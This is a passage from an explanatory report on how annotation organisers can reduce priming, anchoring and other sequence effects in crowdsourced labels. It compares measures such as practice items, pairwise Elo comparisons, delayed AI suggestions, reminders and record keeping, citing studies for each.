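Some influences from earlier items fade quickly, so a pause or an unrelated item before the next tweet should weaken them. In *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (Hettiachchi, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021), Chien-Ju Ho and Ming Yin suggest short breaks before labelling and prompts to reconsider an answer afterwards. They reason that tired or overloaded people rely more on quick, instinctive judgements. They propose experiments to test these ideas, and say the experiments should also measure the effects on expense, time and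 burnout.

Pauses between items could add a lot of time. Serial dependence lasts up to about 20 seconds in the laboratory. A batch of 50 tweets takes about eight minutes at ten seconds per tweet, and 20-second pauses between tweets would add about 16 minutes. Pauses this short would also do little to reduce longer-lasting effects, such as the gambler's fallacy among asylum judges, which carried over from one day to the next.

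Placing unrelated items between similar ones doesn't waste annotators' time if someone needs the labels for both. For example, an organiser with two projects could alternate tweets with photographs. Thomas and colleagues, who studied labels for Microsoft's search engine Bing, recommend mixing search queries within a session so that consecutive pages are clearly different.

Their own data suggest that mixing queries does not fully solve the problem. The Bing judges saw mixed queries in random order, but the second label in a session was still more likely than the third to match the first. Later labels were progressively less likely to match it, until some time after the tenth. Anchoring or a gradual change in strictness would produce this decline, but a judge's stable leniency would not.

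Switching between tasks may also cause errors. In over 300 million small tasks on Microsoft's platform, judges' accuracy on items with known answers was 0.3 percentage points lower for each additional kind of task they worked on that day. But judges who are doing badly at one task may move to another, so the switching may not have caused the errors.

Thomas and colleagues also suggest limiting the number of labels per session, because judges worked faster and gave higher, less varied scores as they went on. The average score rose by about one point per hour on a 100-point scale, so a limit would remove only a small bias.

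### Practice items that show the range

Annotators who have already seen very mild and very abusive tweets have less reason to save the extreme scores for later. The best direct evidence comes from Toker and colleagues' experiment with product reviews, in which three specially chosen practice reviews led to smaller errors than three random ones.

Three practice items may not be enough for other tasks, since the first label in a Bing session had some influence for about ten labels. Ten would add 20% to the cost of a batch of 50, but only about 3% to a batch of 300.

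The practice items can themselves prime all annotators in the same way. Drawing each annotator's items at random from a larger pool, with some from each part of the scale, would reduce this risk. Showing both the full range and how common each kind of item is would be harder. If 5% of tweets are hateful, a realistic set of ten will usually contain none. A set with five hateful tweets shows the range but may lead annotators to expect far too many. Telling them the true share could correct that expectation, but it could also make them miss hateful tweets, just as students missed cancerous cells when they knew such cells were rare.

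### Comparing two items instead of scoring one

A strict annotator and a lenient one may disagree about whether a tweet is hateful but agree that it is worse than another. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error*, therefore ask annotators which of two items is more toxic, for example. They turn the answers into scores with Elo, the rating system used in chess. Elo first calculates how likely tweet A is to "win" against tweet B:

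expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A's rating then changes according to how far the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) differs from the expected one:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

Suppose tweets A and B both start at 1,000 and K is 32. If an annotator finds A more hateful than B, A rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. If an annotator then finds A more hateful than a tweet rated 1,200, A gains 24 points, because that result was less likely.

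Narimanzadeh and colleagues compared this method with majority voting mainly in simulations. Comparisons usually gave more accurate labels when annotators had different ideas of what "toxic" means, and were less affected by careless workers. They neither removed nor exaggerated biases that annotators shared, whereas majority voting exaggerated them. The simulations modelled annotators who understand a label differently, so they are weak evidence that comparisons protect against the influence of earlier items.

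Comparisons also take more work. There are 499,500 possible pairs among 1,000 tweets. Annotators don't need to see them all, because the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of items. Going from 1,000 tweets to 10,000 therefore takes about 13 times as many comparisons, while comparing every pair would take about 100 times as many. The result is a ranking, so someone still has to decide how high a tweet must rank to be labelled hateful.

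Position can also bias comparisons. Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 inexperienced workers two copies of a page of search results, one on a white background and one on a bright green background that made it hard to read. The workers picked the green page 32% of the time when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right. Among experienced judges, who compared about 5,000 pairs of pages, being on the left gave a page an advantage of about two percentage points. Showing each item equally often on each side cancels this advantage in the average, just as varying the order of chatbot responses does.

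*PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to decide what people need to label. To record how excited they were during a video game, players normally rewatch the whole session. Moon and colleagues instead trained a model to compare short stretches of play and predict where excitement would rise or fall. Players then labelled only the clips around those points, and a program filled in the labels for the rest.

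In a test with 25 players, this was less tiring than labelling everything and made players more confident, but only if they could watch each clip once before labelling it. Sixteen players liked this version best. It often didn't save time, because the clips covered about 68% of the recording on average, so watching them twice took 136% of its length. Players rated the results about as accurate as full labelling, though 25 people may be too few to detect a modest difference. The model made the comparisons, so the study doesn't show whether people label better by comparing items. It also didn't test for priming.

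### Separating questions that influence each other

An annotator who has just called a tweet hateful may answer differently when asked whether it is offensive. Organisers can put the two questions on separate screens, ask them in separate rounds or give them to different people.

*Annotation Sensitivity* tested the first two options and found that the layout changed the labels, but it had no independent labels to show which layout was most accurate. With separate rounds, annotators also read every tweet twice and may be tired by the second round. Giving each question to different annotators avoids the fatigue and any influence between the answers. It still doubles the reading, and the organiser can no longer see how one person would use both labels. If a project needs only one of the labels, dropping the other question takes less work.

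### Showing suggestions after the first answer

Organisers can have annotators answer before they see a model's suggestion, so that it can't influence their first answer, and then let them revise. Beck and colleagues warn in *Bias in the Loop* that a strong first impression of an AI system can affect how people see its later output. This is one reason for caution about showing suggestions early, but the accuracy of the first three suggestions made no meaningful difference in the paper's experiment.

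In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of information order on 278 people who rated four products. Everyone first read a product description. Half then saw an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. Participants rated the product on a five-point scale after each step.

The summary moved people's attitudes an estimated 0.89 points in its direction when it came before the reviews, and 0.39 points when it came after. Real reviews had about the same influence in either position. People also seemed to underestimate the summaries' influence. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful although the summary had changed their rating more. They made the opposite mistake in about 5% of cases.

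This experiment measured opinions of products, not labels. It also showed people the summary only after they had read other evidence, whereas annotators who answer before seeing a suggestion have only the item to go on. Baltay and colleagues used a labelling task and showed students a diagnosis after their first answer, but no group saw the diagnosis before answering. A direct test would randomly assign annotators to see the same suggestions before or after answering, and check their final labels against independent ones.

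The main drawback of having annotators label each item unaided first is the extra time. Suggestions cut the time pathologists spent on each tumour image by about two thirds, and most of that saving would disappear. An organiser could instead delay the suggestions for a random tenth of the items. Comparing the labels on those items with the rest would show how strongly the suggestions influence annotators. The unaided labels would also be a fairer test set for the model that made the suggestions.

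### Reminders about bias

A reminder is easy to add, but it can only help with an influence that people can resist. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, in *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, proposed measuring bias by comparing workers' opinions on a topic with the labels they gave. According to Ponzetto (2022), their 2019 follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases*, found that people were more likely to call a statement neutral if they agreed with it. The follow-up also tested ways to counter this bias, including reminders to set one's own opinion aside, and concluded that it can be reduced.

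Narimanzadeh and colleagues are less optimistic, noting that explicit prompts about bias can fail because many of these judgements are deeply rooted. Reminders may work even less well against the influence of earlier items, because people usually know what they think about a debated topic but may not notice that the last tweet has changed how they read this one. Warnings also failed in the laboratory experiments with Chinese characters and blue dots. Annotators might also overcorrect, for example by becoming too strict with statements they agree with.

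### A checklist for organisers

*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) presents a list of 12 biases, adapted from one for business decisions. Before collecting labels, organisers check whether each bias could affect the task. In the example below, workers decide whether products are relevant to the search "paella pan".

| Bias | How it could affect the labels |
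|---|---|
| Self-interest | A bonus for each relevant product encourages workers to say "relevant" |
| Liking | Workers accept products from a brand they like |
| Groupthink | Workers follow other people's labels or customer ratings |
| Salience | A title in capitals or a good photograph attracts attention |
| Confirmation | Workers with a wrong idea of a paella pan look for products that fit it |
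| Availability | Spanish products seem relevant because paella is Spanish |
| Anchoring | A saucepan seems relevant after products that aren't even kitchenware |
| Halo effect | A pan seems relevant because it would suit a similar dish, such as risotto |
| Sunk cost | Workers discover late that there are 50 products, and carry on without interest |
| Overconfidence | Workers who can't tell a paella pan from a frying pan think the task is easy |
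| Disaster neglect | Workers accept the task without considering what poor results could do to their reputation |
| Loss aversion | Workers who doubt they will be paid leave early |

Draws and colleagues mention priming under "liking", but priming can also affect judgements unrelated to liking. The saucepan example shows contrast, because a saucepan seems more like a paella pan after items that are very unlike one. An organiser guided by the name "anchoring" might therefore look for a shift in the wrong direction.

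Draws and colleagues tried out the checklist on a task in which workers rated the viewpoint of search results on questions such as whether zoos should exist. In a pilot with 109 workers, agreement (alpha) was only 0.21. Workers' first ratings correlated with the average of their later ones (0.31), which they interpret as anchoring, although rater leniency would produce the same correlation.

For the main study, the researchers kept only search results with a clear viewpoint and recruited workers with better records. Agreement rose to 0.79, and the correlation fell to 0.04. The checklist prompted the researchers to look for these problems, but the experiment can't show which change helped, or whether either reduced anchoring. Removing unclear items makes agreement easier and removes the items most vulnerable to priming. That is reasonable if a project needs only clear examples, but a model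 that will be used on borderline tweets needs to be trained on some.

### Which records to keep

Without records of what each annotator saw, nobody can check a finished dataset for sequence effects. The most useful records are:

- a code for each annotator that stays the same across batches
- every item the annotator saw, in order, including skipped ones
- when the annotator opened and answered each item, in local time
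- the instructions, layout and any suggestion on the screen
- the first answer and any later changes

The annotator's code makes it possible to adjust for leniency, which is often the largest influence. In the Bing data, the typical scores of the middle half of judges spanned 13 points, even after Thomas and colleagues accounted for session length. Average scores also varied by hour, from 3.8 points below the overall average to 2.7 points above it, and were lowest between 2 and 6 a.m. If judges label one search engine's results at night and another's at lunchtime, the hourly difference in scores could hide a real improvement.

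Time records can also reveal unexpected influences. In April 2021, a Bing quality score that normally varied by about 0.1 points fell by nearly 1.5. The drop coincided with the start of a major religious festival, mostly involved judges in countries where many people observe it, and disappeared when Bing collected new labels. The festival may not have caused the drop, but judging by the records, the search engine probably didn't either. Thomas and colleagues recommend collecting labels for all the systems under comparison at the same time, and having judges label some items at more than one time.

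Storing the data costs little. Privacy is a bigger concern, since working hours can reveal a lot about a person, perhaps even their religion. Publishing anonymous codes, item order and time since the start of the session would support many analyses without exact dates. In the workshop papers collected by Hettiachchi and colleagues, Gianluca Demartini, Kevin Roitero and Stefano Mizzaro argue for measuring bias and reporting it with the data, so that users can decide whether to adjust for it. Organisers need to have kept the records to measure it.

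### Deliberate priming

Priming can be useful when the aim is to produce good ideas. In 2011, Lewis, Dontcheva and Gerber used pictures to influence people's mood during creative work on a computer, and reported that positive pictures improved the participants' ideas. In a labelling task, the same pictures might lead annotators to rate every review as more positive.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) tried to influence how people state the preferences used to train an AI system. The system infers what people want from their choices, using an assumed rule for how they choose. For example, someone comparing two clips of a delivery robot might prefer the one in which it delivers more parcels, or the one in which it makes better decisions given where it started. If people follow a different rule from the assumed one, the system can learn the wrong goal.

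The researchers tried three methods intended to change how people express their goals without changing the goals themselves: showing people the quantities on which the assumed rule depends, training them to follow the rule, and rewording the question. All three brought people's choices closer to the rule. Calculating the quantities requires already knowing the goal, which is possible in an experiment, but a developer trying to find out what people want usually doesn't know it. Training and rewording don't have this limitation, but once people have learned to follow a rule, their choices can't show how well it describes the way they would otherwise choose.

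Guidance is easiest to defend when it explains the question and leaves annotators to judge each item. "Consider how the people described in the tweet would read it" does this, whereas "Most tweets about immigrants in this batch are harmless" suggests the answer. Sap and colleagues' instructions about dialect fall between the two, because they explained why context matters but also included examples that pointed towards "not toxic".

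Organisers may sometimes want to decide the answer themselves, for instance by ruling that a particular slur always counts as hateful. The labels then measure how well annotators applied the rule, and presenting them as people's views would be misleading. Organisers could measure how much the guidance changes the labels by giving it to a random half of the annotators, but they would need an independent standard to judge whether the change is an improvement.

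### The measures compared

The table lists the measures from the strongest evidence to the weakest. Record keeping comes last because it doesn't reduce errors by itself.

| Measure | Evidence | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping positions in comparisons | Large tests found a position bias, which swapping cancels in the average | Little extra work, but single comparisons remain biased |
| Practice items that show the range | A controlled test on product reviews found smaller errors | Extra labels; practice items can become a shared prime |
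| Separating questions | A controlled test found different labels, but not which were more accurate | More reading and possibly more fatigue |
| Reminders | Reported to reduce the influence of annotators' opinions; similar warnings failed against other effects in the laboratory | Possible overcorrection |
| Comparing items instead of scoring them | Mostly simulations, which did not focus on earlier items | More judgements, and no cut-off between labels |
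| Showing suggestions after the first answer | A controlled test of order, but on opinions of products | Most of the time saved by suggestions |
| Checklist | One case study that changed both the items and the workers | Organisers' time |
| Breaks, unrelated items and session limits | Proposed because some effects fade and annotators tire | Longer sessions or more task switching |
| Deliberate priming | Can change ideas and stated preferences; no evidence of more accurate labels | Organisers may end up deciding the answers |
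| Keeping records | Makes sequence effects and other biases detectable | Annotators' privacy |
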